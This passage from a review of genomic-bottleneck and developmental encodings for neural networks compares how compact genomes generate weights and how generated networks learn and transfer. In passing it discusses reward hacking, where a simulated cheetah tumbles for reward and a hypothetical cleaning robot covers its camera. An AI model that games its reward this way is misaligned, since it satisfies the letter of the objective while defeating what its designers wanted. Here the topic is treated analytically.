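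Four runs could be enough to show a difference if it is large. If 80 per cent of uncompressed runs end in a strange gait, the chance that four runs would all be normal is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If only half do, it is 1 in 16. This calculation assumes that the four compressed runs are independent. Runs that start from the same genome all inherit the same gait, so four of them would be closer to one observation than four. The article does not specify whether each run had its own genome.

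There was also no comparison with a simpler regularizer. This could have been weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero during training, or a smaller network trained directly, with about as many parameters as the genome. If either also produced normal running, the effect would not be specific to the genome. An equally useful control would be to repeat the outer loop with g-networks large enough to copy every weight accurately, because the compressed network has been through many cycles of training and regeneration, which might themselves favour steadier gaits. Without such a control, it is hard to know whether the narrow genome made the difference, particularly as 4.9-fold compression is mild. Shuvaev and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting 90 per cent of a network's weights barely reduced its accuracy.

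They also treat strange gaits as a kind of overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training conditions that do not hold elsewhere. As evidence, they tested the networks under stronger gravity, where the uncompressed ones adapted more slowly. But a gait that earns a high reward by tumbling may be a good solution to the problem as the designer wrote it down, in which case the reward formula is at fault. A regularizer can help only if the unwanted solution is more complicated than the intended one. This may be true of running, because a regular stride repeats the same movement. But if a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no dirt, covering its camera is far simpler than cleaning the room, so a preference for simple networks could make reward hacking more likely.

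### How these ratios compare with biology

Alexei Koulakov, one of the paper's senior researchers, puts the capacity of the cortex's wiring at about 280 terabytes and the compression the genome must achieve at 400,000-fold, which he told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that technology "cannot yet match". If his figure is right, the digit network's 322-fold compression falls short by a factor of about 1,200, BeamRider's 3,571-fold by about 110, and HalfCheetah's 4.9-fold by more than 80,000. These factors are rough because the models' ratios are based on parameters rather than bits.

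The news item also describes the algorithm's compression as unprecedented in AI. This is wrong by the measure that Shuvaev and colleagues use, because the Atari networks that Such and colleagues built from seeds had already reached higher compression ratios in 2017.

As with HyperNEAT, adding neurons can also raise the compression ratio without improving the genome. Doubling the digit network's hidden neurons from 800 to 1,600 would raise the ratio from 1,038 to 1,994, but the smallest genome would grow only from 613 parameters to 638, and the task would be no harder. Part of the huge ratio in biology may likewise reflect the brain's size more than its innate knowledge, so reaching 400,000-fold compression with a large enough artificial network would not in itself show that a genome can encode what an animal knows at birth.

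### What makes a task compressible

Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that some networks can be both compressible and good at their task, and their experiments support this well for the tasks they tested. Digit recognition suits a small genome because digits have a lot of regular structure and many different sets of weights can recognize them.

A small genome may not be able to generate a solution for every behaviour. Suppose each of the 60,000 training images were given a random label from 0 to 9. Recording all the labels would take 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000 bits. At eight bits per parameter, the best digit genome holds about 15,800 bits. A standard result in information theory implies that a decoder chosen before the labels were drawn could be expected to get at most about a third of them right using that genome. The p-network has 636,010 weights, which is more than enough to store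 all the labels. The images and the size of the network are the same as with the real labels, but random labels have no regularity for a short genome to exploit.

Real behaviours fall somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to tell where. Building a web probably involves much repetition, like running, whereas recognizing the smell of a particular predator might depend on a more arbitrary fact about the world. One such fact takes little information to encode, but a long list takes much more. An animal also needs many abilities, and a brain that provides all of them should be harder to compress than a network that only classifies digits. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a separate set of g-networks for each task, so their results do not show how the required genome size grows when one genome has to provide for several behaviours.

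The scores also depend on the decoder, so they are not an upper limit on what genomes of these sizes can do. Lachi and colleagues found that at high compression, a genome performs better if it specifies probability distributions for the connections between cell types, from which development randomly draws the individual weights.

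## Wiring by cell type, by chance and by growth

A g-network computes a definite weight for every pair of labelled neurons, but neurons in an embryo have no such individual labels. The embryo's genes produce different types of cell, chance determines many of the details, and connections form while the brain is still growing. Several models build some of these features into the decoder, which changes what a short genome can describe.

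### Wiring rules between genes

Whether two real neurons connect depends partly on the proteins that each of them makes. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, turn this into a decoder that multiplies three matrices:

*W* = *X*ᵢ *O* *X*ₒᵀ.

Each row of *X*ᵢ lists how strongly one source neuron expresses each of *G* genes, and *X*ₒ does the same for the target neurons. The small matrix *O* has a row and a column for every gene. Each entry sets how much one gene in the source and one in the target together strengthen or weaken the connection, and the connection's weight is the sum of these effects over all pairs of genes.

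Suppose there are two genes. Gene 1 in a source adds 2 to the weight if the target expresses gene 1 and −1 if it expresses gene 2. Gene 2 in a source adds 1 if the target expresses gene 2 and nothing otherwise. A source with only gene 1 then has a weight of 2 to a gene-1 target and −1 to a gene-2 target. A source with both genes has weights of 2 and 0, so it has no direct effect on the gene-2 target.

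Gradient descent optimizes the expression levels, *X*, and the interaction matrix, *O*. For each batch of images, the error passes back through the generated weights to *X* and *O*, much as Hamidi and colleagues trained their g-network, and the decoder then generates new weights. This adds little training time when the decoder only multiplies matrices. Training a two-layer network this way took 97 seconds, compared with 89 for ordinary training.

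The first test used a single layer of weights connecting the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to ten outputs. The generated network reached nearly 25 per cent accuracy with one gene and above 80 per cent with five. With nine it reached 93 per cent, matching ordinary training. But each gene needs an expression level for every pixel, so nine genes take about 90 per cent as many parameters as the 7,840 weights they generate.

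The 93 per cent follows from algebra, and nine genes would have been enough whatever the images showed. With *G* genes, the ten outputs have to share *G* patterns of weights across the pixels. A classifier picks the output with the highest score, so adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change its choice, and only nine differences between the scores matter. Nine genes can therefore reproduce the decisions of any single-layer classifier with ten outputs.

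The large savings come from a spatial version, in which a neuron's position determines its gene expression. The neurons are arranged on a grid, and each gene has a centre and a width *σ*. Expression falls off with distance *d* from the centre as exp(−(*d*/*σ*)²), so a gene takes three numbers per layer however many neurons the layer has. In this version, the single-layer network passed 80 per cent with less than 2 per cent of the parameters.

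Barabási and colleagues then added a hidden layer of 784 neurons, giving the network 622,496 weights. Both sets of connections share one interaction matrix, so by their formula ten genes need 10 × (10 + 6) = 160 parameters. With about that many parameters, a compression ratio of roughly 4,000, the network scored above 80 per cent. With about 600, under 0.1 per cent of the number of weights, it passed 90 per cent. The smallest digit genome of Shuvaev and colleagues is about that size but scores only 79 per cent.

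This is a clear improvement, but little of it may be due to biology. Barabási and colleagues also tried a baseline that builds the weights from fixed random patterns and learns only how to mix them. On the two-layer network it did about as well as the spatial genes, which suggests that digit recognition is a very compressible task. The scores are the highest that each run reached on the test images, so they are slightly inflated.

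Barabási and colleagues regard the reuse of filters in convolutional networks as unbiological, so they gave every neuron its own filter. This raised the size of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, from 61,706 weights to 423,038. A network grown from a genome of 29,457 parameters scored 96.7 per cent on digits, against 98.95 for the ordinary version. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a genome with as many parameters as the ordinary version scored 52.5 per cent against 50.6. Most of this compression only matches the saving that reusing filters already gives.

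They also optimized genomes for how well the generated network learns. In each trial, the network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar written characters, took two steps of gradient descent, and had to classify new examples. Directly encoded starting weights led to 89.5 per cent accuracy. A genome compressed 10-fold reached 90.5 per cent, one compressed 25-fold reached 89.3, and a spatial genome compressed 1,000-fold reached 83.2. When the outer optimization loop ran longer, the direct network began to overfit and its accuracy fell, while the accuracy of the generated networks held steady. The bottleneck may therefore act as a regularizer here, although stopping the direct network's training early gave nearly the same result.

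### Connection probabilities

*Probabilistic skeletons endow brain-like neural networks with innate computing capabilities* (Stöckl, Lang and Maass, 2021) uses a genome that is a table of connection probabilities, one for each pair of neuron types. The decoder looks up the types of two neurons and connects them at random with the listed probability. Two networks from the same genome therefore have different wiring diagrams with the same statistics.

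The neurons in these networks exchange brief pulses, or spikes, which makes gradients hard to calculate, so the outer loop is an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the genome and moves towards those that score better. According to the summary in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026), the resulting networks can perform basic computations and control movement without any learning. They need a fair number of neuron types to do this, which offers one explanation of why the brain has so many.

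Random wiring can compute reliably when populations of neurons are large, because the number of connections per neuron then varies little relative to its average. Suppose a neuron connects to each of 100 neurons of another type with probability 0.2. It gets 20 connections on average, with a standard deviation of 4, or 20 per cent of the average. With 10,000 possible partners, it gets 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 40, or 2 per cent. In large populations, a computation will therefore work in nearly every individual if it depends on how much input one population sends to another, but not if it depends on which particular neurons connect.

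Animals seem to need more than cell types to specify their wiring. *Structural and functional properties of a probabilistic model of neuronal connectivity* describes models of a spinal cord network that drives swimming. When the connection probabilities came from a few recordings from pairs of neurons, only about 60 per cent of the generated networks produced swimming. A later model took the neurons' positions along the body and the frequency of connections from detailed anatomical reconstructions, and all of its networks produced swimming. Nobody optimized either model for swimming. Because the models differ in both positions and connection frequencies, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from position alone.

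Wiring rules based on cell type can be very short. Granier and colleagues consider a model cortex with 10 areas, each with 100 neurons of each of 10 types. Recording whether each of the 10,000 neurons connects to each other neuron takes 10⁸ bits. If the genome instead treats the neurons of one type in one area as a population, and assigns one of four kinds of projection to every pair of populations, it needs 20,000 bits. If every pair of areas also follows one of four standard tables of cell-type connections, it needs only 1,000. (They print larger totals of 10¹⁰, 2×10⁵ and 2,000 bits, but these do not follow from their own formulas.) The last step works only if cortical areas repeat a few standard circuits, and they cite considerable anatomical evidence for this.

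### Random weights and individual differences

Lachi and colleagues keep the cell types but make the strength of each connection random. For source type *i* and target type *j*, the genome holds a mean *μ*ᵢⱼ and a spread *σ*ᵢⱼ. The decoder then draws a separate weight for every pair of neurons:

*w* = *μ*ᵢⱼ + *σ*ᵢⱼ*ε*,

where *ε* is a new random number from a bell curve each time. With 30 source types and 20 target types, the genome has 1,200 numbers, regardless of how many neurons there are. If all neurons belong to one type, the result is an ordinary random starting network. If every neuron has its own type, the genome has two numbers per weight and is longer than a direct encoding.

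Random draws give all 800 hidden neurons different incoming weights, which makes neurons of the same type useful in different ways. If every spread were zero, hidden neurons of one type would have the same incoming weights and would always respond identically, so 800 neurons of 20 types could do no more than 20 neurons.

Sampling does better than the deterministic g-networks at higher compression but worse at low compression. Lachi and colleagues attribute this reversal to a training penalty that keeps the spreads from shrinking to zero. They describe the deterministic method as the special case with no spread, but a g-network also gives every neuron its own label, while the sampled version groups neurons by type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

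Lachi and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from Ant, a simulated four-legged animal that has to run forward. They compared networks sampled from one optimized genome with 64 cell types to the "mean network", in which every weight equals its mean. Over 100 trials, the sampled networks earned substantially more reward on average.

This is possible because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss is (*w*² − 1)², so that 1 and −1 are both perfect. Networks with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 each have a loss of 0.56, but a network with their average weight, 0, has a loss of 1. Lachi and colleagues generalize this with an approximation for small spreads. The average loss of the sampled networks minus the loss of the mean network is

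½ Σ *λ*ₖ E[*ρ*ₖ²],

where *λ*ₖ is the curvature of the loss in direction *k*, and *ρ*ₖ is how far a sampled network lies from the mean in that direction. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in a bowl, sampling does harm. It helps only where the downward curves outweigh the upward ones. Lachi and colleagues argue that gradient descent shrinks the spread in the upward directions and widens it in the downward ones, and they suggest that the mean settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves both ways.

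The result does not show that a species would do better with random wiring than without it. Training rewarded the genome only for the performance of its sampled networks, so the mean network is a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would be a genome optimized from the start with no spread. The closest available comparison favours fixed weights. Even with as many cell types as neurons in each hidden layer, sampled networks earned only about 75 per cent of an ordinarily trained network's reward on Ant and 45 per cent on HalfCheetah.

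The higher average doesn't depend on differences between individuals. If every animal drew its weights from the same random seed, all their brains would be identical, but the neurons within each brain would still vary. With seven more bits, the genome could also store the seed of the best of 100 sampled networks, and every animal would then perform better than the present average. Animals have no known way to store such a seed, so in practice their neurons vary both within each brain and between individuals.

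Differences between individuals could still help when conditions change. Lachi and colleagues tested 100 networks from one genome on Ant with normal legs and with longer ones. The scores varied widely but went together, with a correlation of 0.64, so some networks were simply better runners. With a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal, the scores on rough ground and on stairs were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.065. Some networks did well on one terrain and badly on the other. (The article's text describes training on all terrains together, but a figure caption describes training on stairs alone, which would make poor scores on rough ground less surprising.)

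A population of such specialists is harder to wipe out. If half of them survive only on stairs and half only on rough ground, a change of terrain kills half the population, but it could kill all of a uniform one. The experiments show that one genome can produce this variety. They do not include generations whose survival depends on it, so we don't yet know whether the protection justifies the loss in average performance.

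### Growing a network

In all these models, the experimenter decides how many neurons there are, and the decoder connects them in one step. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grow the neurons as well as the connections. The p-network starts as a single node, or as a few inputs linked directly to outputs. Every node has a state, a list of numbers that loosely corresponds to the chemical contents of a cell. The genome consists of three small networks shared by every node.

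1. Nodes exchange states with their neighbours, and the first small network updates each state. This repeats until information could have crossed the whole p-network.
2. The second small network reads each node's state and decides whether the node should produce a new one.
3. Each new node connects to its parent and to the parent's immediate neighbours. Its state is the average of its parents' states.
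4. The third small network reads the states of each pair of nodes and sets the weight between them.
5. In some runs, the program then removes connections whose weights fall below a threshold.

When a single node produces its first child, the child's state is an exact copy of its own. Any later difference between the two has to come from how they connect to the rest of the network. The rules therefore have to make nodes differ as well as add them, without using coordinates or labels.

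The genome stays the same size however large the p-network grows. Najarro and colleagues optimized the genome with an evolution strategy and, in a second version, with gradient descent. They tested the method on a simple logic function, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, recognizing digits reduced to 64 pixels, and imitating recorded HalfCheetah movements. They describe the results as competitive but short of the state of the art. The tests are much easier than the driving task that Koutnik and colleagues solved ten years earlier without growth.

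Glybovets and Medvid (2025), in *MorphoNAS*, simulate growth with chemicals that spread across a grid. They evolved one genome to produce 31 neurons and 87 connections. Its first cell is a progenitor, which can divide or become a neuron. In a time step, this cell releases 0.429 units of the first chemical into its square. The chemical then spreads according to a table in the genome. 7 per cent stays in the square and 35 per cent moves to one particular neighbouring square, so growth has a direction from the start. A third chemical suppresses the first, reducing it by about 15 per cent where the third chemical's concentration is 0.5.

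A progenitor cell divides if the relevant local concentration exceeds 0.599, and otherwise becomes a neuron if another threshold, 0.570, is passed. Neurons extend axons towards higher concentrations, up to a length of 10. The axons connect to any neuron they reach where the concentration exceeds 0.753. A new connection's weight is *c*/(1 + *d*), where *c* is the concentration at the target and *d* is the distance, so a concentration of 0.9 at a distance of 2 gives 0.3. Growth ends after 215 steps.

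This genome has about 50 numbers, and the target specified only three: the number of neurons, the number of connections and the number of neurons without inputs. Evolution can therefore steer the growth process to hit a target, but this does not demonstrate compression, because the genome contains more numbers than the target. Evolution was run 20 times on each of 20 such targets and succeeded at least once on every one. On the hardest, with 30 neurons and 232 connections, it succeeded in 25 per cent of runs.

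The networks also had to balance a pole on a cart. In 94 of 100 runs, the initial population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect controller, so no evolution was needed. Glybovets and Medvid take this as a sign that growth tends to produce workable networks. They also cite earlier work in which more than 3 per cent of networks with random weights could do the task. At that rate, virtually every population of 500 would contain a solution, whereas 94 successes in 100 imply that only about 0.6 per cent of random genomes produce one. Growth may therefore produce pole-balancers less often than random weights do, although the two studies may define success differently, and some genomes grow too few neurons for the task.

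When Glybovets and Medvid penalized large networks, 72 per cent of the runs ended with six or seven neurons. The task requires four inputs and two outputs, so the six-neuron controllers have only input and output neurons.

### Eighty-five neurons and an ordinary training run

*Structure as Computation* (Zhou, 2026) describes a network grown with rules that nobody optimized for any task. Zhou inferred the rules, which switch 15 genes on and off, from gene activity in mouse cells at ten stages of development. Over 60 steps of division, movement and maturation, a single stem cell becomes 5,000 cells. Only 85 of these are mature neurons, and most of the others are still progenitors.

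The connections between the 85 neurons become a fixed layer in an image classifier. Before training, the classifier performs at chance on digits. It scores 92 per cent after one pass through the training images and 97 per cent after ten. On CIFAR-10, it rises from chance to 41 per cent after one pass and eventually reaches about 50 per cent.

The network therefore has no innate ability at the task and learns it by ordinary gradient descent. Training adjusts 66,640 weights from the pixels to the neurons and 850 from the neurons to the outputs, while the grown layer has only 85 × 85 = 7,225 entries. Zhou argues that the grown wiring makes this learning unusually fast, and reports that a random layer of the same density did not learn rapidly, but gives no scores for it after training. The claim is doubtful, because deleting the grown layer would leave an ordinary network with 85 hidden neurons,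 and such networks usually learn digits quickly. Even the single-layer classifier that Barabási and colleagues trained reached 93 per cent. Training the network without the grown layer would show whether the wiring speeds up learning.

The connection count also makes it unclear what the random control matched. Zhou reports 200,400 synapses, about 28 for every entry in the layer's matrix, so they cannot all connect different pairs of neurons.

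### What each code can describe

| Code | Cheap to encode | Impossible to encode |
|---|---|---|
| Gene interactions (Barabási and colleagues) | Broad regions of neurons with similar connections | More independent patterns of weights than there are genes |
| Connection probabilities (Stöckl and colleagues) | How densely one type connects to another | Which members of two large types connect |
| Weight distributions (Lachi and colleagues) | The average strength and variety of connections between types | The exact weight of one connection, if the spread is above zero |
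| Neural developmental programs (Najarro and colleagues) | The same local structure at any size | Different roles for nodes with identical states and surroundings |
| Chemical growth (Glybovets and Medvid) | Connections that follow chemical gradients | Negative weights, and so direct inhibition |

The size of the specification needed to connect each of 100 neurons to its own partner and no other depends strongly on the code. A CPPN needs only a narrow Gaussian of the distance between positions. The gene-interaction code needs 100 independent patterns and therefore 100 genes, which by its formula means 30,000 parameters for a matrix of 10,000 weights. An earlier version of that model applied a threshold to the result, so a few graded genes could produce the same wiring. Barabási and colleagues dropped the threshold because gradient descent needs a smooth function.

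Connection probabilities fail differently, because they can't specify exact pairs of neurons. A probability of 1 in 100 gives each neuron one connection on average, but a connection reaches the right partner only 1 per cent of the time, and 37 per cent of the neurons get no connection. Exact pairing would require a separate type for every neuron, which would turn the table back into a full list of connections.

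Brains contain orderly maps that come close to this pattern, such as the one from the eye to the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain. Barabási and colleagues describe how graded chemical markers lay out a rough version of the map. Spontaneous activity and competition between axons then refine it before the eyes open. Activity in the network that the genome has built can therefore supply some of the precision that the genome does not specify.

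## What happens when a generated network goes on learning

After the decoder has produced a network's weights, gradient descent or another learning rule can go on adjusting them, just as neural activity refines the visual system's rough map. The genome then supplies only a starting point, which might speed up later learning on the original task or on new ones. But that learning might also erase what the genome installed.

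### A head start on the same task

When Shuvaev and colleagues went on training their generated networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the networks started well ahead of those with random initial weights but did not learn any faster. They shifted each generated network's learning curve along the time axis until its start met the random network's curve, and the two curves matched from there on. A generated network that starts at 76 per cent accuracy therefore saves only the training that a random network needs to reach 76 per cent.

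They found this surprising, but their outer loop rewarded only the score before training, not how quickly gradient descent could improve the weights. The genome also had no control over the learning rule.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) selected networks only on their score after training and got nearly the opposite result. Their genome lists every weight, so its compression ratio is 1 and the experiment tests selection for learning without a bottleneck. The task was to learn facts about a set of items, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. In each generation, gradient descent trained 100 networks for 100 passes through the data. The three with the lowest error became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before training, plus random noise. Unlike in the genomic-bottleneck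 algorithm, nothing a parent learned could pass directly into the genome.

An unevolved network needed an average of 1,597 passes to exceed 99 per cent accuracy. After 4,000 generations, the evolved network needed 148, though its error before training had not fallen. On a pole-balancing task, networks evolved in the same way for 2,000 generations kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones.

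Midler and Pan Vazquez interpret the faster learning as support for the Baldwin effect, but the evolved network may have learned faster partly because its weights were larger. Training often starts slowly from very small weights, and the original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each generation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Over 4,000 generations without selection, this noise would add up to a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63, roughly ten times that of the original weights.

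Larger weights might also explain why the evolved networks learned all levels of the hierarchy together, whereas ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before they separated birds from fish. A control that picked parents at random for 4,000 generations would show how much selection contributed. The 148 passes have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the repeated runs all began from one evolved network.

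A genome can also speed up learning by specifying the learning rule. In Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, all the modifiable weights start at random, and the genome determines how activity changes them. If *x* is the activity of the source neuron and *y* that of the target, the weight changes at each step by

Δ*w* = *m*(*Axy* + *Bx* + *Cy* + *D*),

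where *m* is a signal from a further neuron that turns learning up or down. With separate values of *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* for every connection, the genome would be four times as long as a list of the weights. Wang and colleagues instead calculate each coefficient by multiplying a number that belongs to the source neuron by one that belongs to the target. For 100 sources and 100 targets, this takes 4 × (100 + 100) = 800 numbers instead of 40,000, and the rule governs 10,000 connections.

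These networks each controlled an agent in randomly generated mazes, which it had to explore before it could find short routes to the goal. In very difficult mazes, a network with about 1,300 genome parameters did better than one with over 20,000 that adapted only through its internal activity. Every maze was new, so the outer loop can't have stored a route in the genome. The genome instead holds a compressed way of learning, rather like a rat's inherited ability to map any space it enters.

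### Transfer from one set of images to another

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that a bottleneck would keep the general features of a task and discard the incidental ones, so that a network generated from such a genome would learn related tasks faster. In the first test, they took the digit network at 322-fold compression and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. But it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

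The researchers suspect that the genome had overfitted to digits, and that the digit and clothing collections are both too simple to call for general features of images. The shuffled digit weights support this somewhat, since they still sped up digit learning. If their spread of values also helps with clothing, the weights' original arrangement must have done enough harm to cancel the benefit. Training the shuffled network on clothing would be an easy way to check whether the spread helps there.

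The deeper CIFAR-10 network did much better. Shuvaev and colleagues trained it to read house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN dataset). Training from random weights took about 20 passes through the data. Starting from all the weights of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network took one pass, and starting from the compressed network worked just as well. The genome therefore kept everything that helped with the new task, even at 92-fold compression.

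They then transferred only some of the layers and gave the rest random weights. When they transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes if the layer came from the genome, and after 4.8 if it came directly from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The compressed version was also significantly faster when they transferred the first two layers. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain features common to both sets of images and that compression extracts these features well.

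The first layer's result is weak evidence that compression helps, because the genome hardly compresses that layer. In the standard design they cite, whose total size matches theirs exactly, the layer has 2,592 weights and 96 biases. Two g-networks with a total of 1,662 parameters generate these values, so the compression ratio is about 1.6. The result for the first two layers together is better evidence, since the ratio there is about 26. But the generated weights may simply have had a scale that made training easier. Shuffling the weights within each layer would separate the effect of their scale from that of the features.

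Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute this to the layers being specific to the original photographs. This is plausible, since an output neuron that stood for aeroplanes now has to stand for a digit. But transferring all nine layers, including these two, cut training to one pass. The last two layers may slow learning mainly when the layers below them are random, because their inputs are then quite unlike those they were adjusted to.

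The relation between the two tasks seems to matter more than compression does. Ordinary weights also transferred well from the photographs to house numbers, so the tasks must share useful features, and the genome preserved them. Depth probably helps too. The digit network has only one hidden layer, which leaves little room for general features separate from the answer.

### The cheetah under stronger gravity

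Shuvaev and colleagues also raised gravity by 50 per cent for HalfCheetah, the simulated running animal, partly to mimic how an animal's body grows heavier during its life. The task and the reward formula stayed the same.

The network from the 4.9-fold compressed genome performed poorly at first in the new conditions, so its innate ability to run did not carry over directly, but it improved relatively quickly, over several hundred episodes. A fully trained uncompressed network learned much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking. They say the uncompressed network had learned to tumble and slide on its back, which works only under the old gravity, and has to unlearn this before it can find something better.

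This shows that the compressed network was a better starting point than a particular kind of trained network, but not that it was better than a random start under the new gravity. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of compression from the effect of gait. An uncompressed network that happened to run normally might have adapted just as fast, in which case the benefit came from the gait, however the network acquired it. Shuvaev and colleagues' explanation predicts this, and they could have tested it, since some of their uncompressed networks did run normally.

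### Transfer across generations

In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025), Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues asked whether evolving networks can build on what earlier generations could do. They gave each method a series of increasingly difficult tasks and ran every condition ten times. Among the evolutionary methods, only HyperNEAT used an indirect encoding. The others included NEAT, which evolves the network itself, and CMA-ES, which evolves a list of weights. For comparison, they trained networks with PPO, a widely used gradient-based reinforcement-learning method.

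In one series, a network had to report whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd or even, and each new level added an input. Both direct encodings solved every level. HyperNEAT made some progress at first, but its scores soon dropped. In another series, a simple robot had to pass seven points in a maze in the right order. NEAT reached about five on average, HyperNEAT and CMA-ES about three, and PPO only one.

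These results fit what Clune and colleagues found about exceptions, since adding a skill without spoiling an old one usually means changing some weights and leaving others alone. But HyperNEAT tends to change many weights at once, which can help when small changes bring no improvement. In a simpler maze, where heading straight for the target leads into a dead end, HyperNEAT found the way round and PPO got stuck.

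The study provides limited evidence about compression because it tests only one compact encoding, HyperNEAT, which Nisioti and colleagues tuned on the odd-or-even task. HyperNEAT's results also depend on where the experimenter places the neurons. None of the evolved networks learned during its lifetime. Only the genome carried over from one task to the next, so HyperNEAT's poor results don't contradict the fast learning of house numbers, where gradient descent could change each weight separately.

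PPO got stuck at the first level of the odd-or-even series, but it solved the six-input version perfectly when it trained on that version from the start. The network was therefore capable of the task, and the change from one task to another caused the failure. NEAT, by contrast, did slightly worse without the easier levels.

### Learning in networks that grew

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, added learning to MorphoNAS, which grows networks using simulated chemicals. They grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested each on balancing a pole for up to 500 time steps. Each genome has 54 parameters. One network they picture has only 13 connections, so it is smaller than its genome. In later evolutionary runs, the networks typically had about 300 connections, a compression ratio of 5 or 6.

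After growth, each weight followed the rule

Δ*w* = *ηxy* − *λw*,

where *x* and *y* are again the activities of the two neurons. If *η* is positive, neurons that are active together strengthen their connection, which is called Hebbian learning. If *η* is negative, they weaken it. The second term makes every weight decay towards zero. No reward or error signal enters the rule.

Medvid and colleagues tried 75 combinations of *η* and *λ* on every network. Learning did little for networks that started with low scores. Those that initially scored below 200 made up 95 per cent of the total. Only 15 per cent of them improved, even with the best settings for each, and the average gain was about 2 points. Of the networks that started between 350 and 450, 93 per cent improved, and the average gain was 61 points. For these networks, weakening usually worked better than strengthening.

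But the settings had to suit the individual network. When all the networks that started between 350 and 450 used the same settings, 86 per cent of the possible gain disappeared. Learning could also make a network worse, and the rate of harm rose with starting ability, from 1.3 per cent in the weakest group to 48.5 per cent among networks that started between 450 and 475. Some of this increase is inevitable, since a network that drops the pole almost at once can hardly get worse, but it still shows that learning does not simply add to innate competence.

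Learning was most useful when conditions changed. Medvid and colleagues doubled gravity, or made the pole ten times heavier, 200 steps into an attempt. Switching learning on only at that point still gave 66 to 69 per cent of the benefit of having it on throughout, so the networks were adapting to the change and not only benefiting from earlier adjustments.

In 180 evolutionary runs on pole-balancing and on Acrobot, a task in which the network has to swing up a two-part pendulum, Medvid and colleagues compared fixed weights, fixed learning settings and learning settings that evolved with the genome. Evolving the settings never gave better final scores than having no learning. When part of the pendulum suddenly became heavier, the runs with evolving settings took a median of 10 generations to reach a score that the runs without learning reached in 3. Evolution found wiring that could cope with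 the change, and having to search for good learning settings as well only slowed it down.

### Why selection can leave a behaviour to learning

In another recent experiment, evolution did the reverse and came to rely more and more on learning. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) evolved short mathematical expressions instead of neural networks. An expression turns each set of inputs into one number, which a separate learner, fitted afresh to every expression, uses to predict the right answer. Only the prediction after learning counts towards fitness, and offspring inherit the expression but nothing the learner learned. Le also recorded how accurate the expression was by itself, which corresponds to innate performance.

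One task was four-input parity, in which each input is 1 or −1 and the right answer is the product of four of them. Evolution ran for 100 generations, with a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) as the learner. Accuracy after learning rose from 71 to 100 per cent. The best expression's accuracy by itself fell from 71 to 39 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The arithmetic of the task shows how this can happen. An expression that multiplies the four inputs gives the answer directly and needs no learner. If the expression adds them instead, the result is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the right answer alternates between 1 and −1 from each sum to the next. A learner that can store the right answer for each of the five sums therefore gets every input right. Without the learner, the sign of the sum is right for 5 of the 16 possible inputs and wrong for 5, and the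 sum is zero for the other 6.

Both expressions score 100 per cent after learning, so selection favours neither, and evolution will tend to produce whichever is easier to find. With the random forest as the learner, all 30 runs succeeded, and the typical successful expression combined inputs only in pairs. With a learner that could only rescale the expression's output, 14 runs succeeded, and the expressions had to combine all four inputs. With no learner, only two runs succeeded. The random forest made a solution much easier to evolve and removed the need to build most of it into the genome.

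Le examined 63 combinations of task and learning method. In four of them, the expression came to perform the whole task by itself, and three of those four had no learner. In 44, the gap between innate and learned accuracy widened over the generations. The Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes innate, might suggest that the gap would narrow.

The difference probably lies in the penalty for learning. Le cites work by Giles Mayley in which learning hides a genome's faults from selection, and a behaviour becomes innate only if the penalty for learning it outweighs this effect. Learning carries no penalty in Le's experiment, because Le counts mistakes only after the learner has finished. The same is true of Midler and Pan Vazquez's networks, which also gained nothing in innate performance. In the survival model of Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast,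 an animal can die of its early mistakes, and the genomes with high innate scores take over.

A species that can learn a lot may still inherit much of its behaviour, because mistakes made while learning may be harmful. Le's results come from expressions with a single output and a ready-made learner supplied by the experimenter, so they illustrate this mechanism but don't show how strong it is in animals.

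### Whether the innate part survives

None of these studies measures how much of an innate behaviour remains after long training. Le tracks innate accuracy across generations, not within one lifetime. The CIFAR-10 curves do not answer this either, because once a generated network and a random one have reached the same score, the score does not indicate whether the generated network still relies on what it inherited.

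The compressed HalfCheetah networks kept their normal gait through further learning, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that inherited behaviour can survive it. But normal running also earned a high reward, so training was unlikely to remove it. The slow start on clothing pictures suggests that inherited weights can hinder learning a new task for a while, though it does not show how much of the old ability remained by the end.

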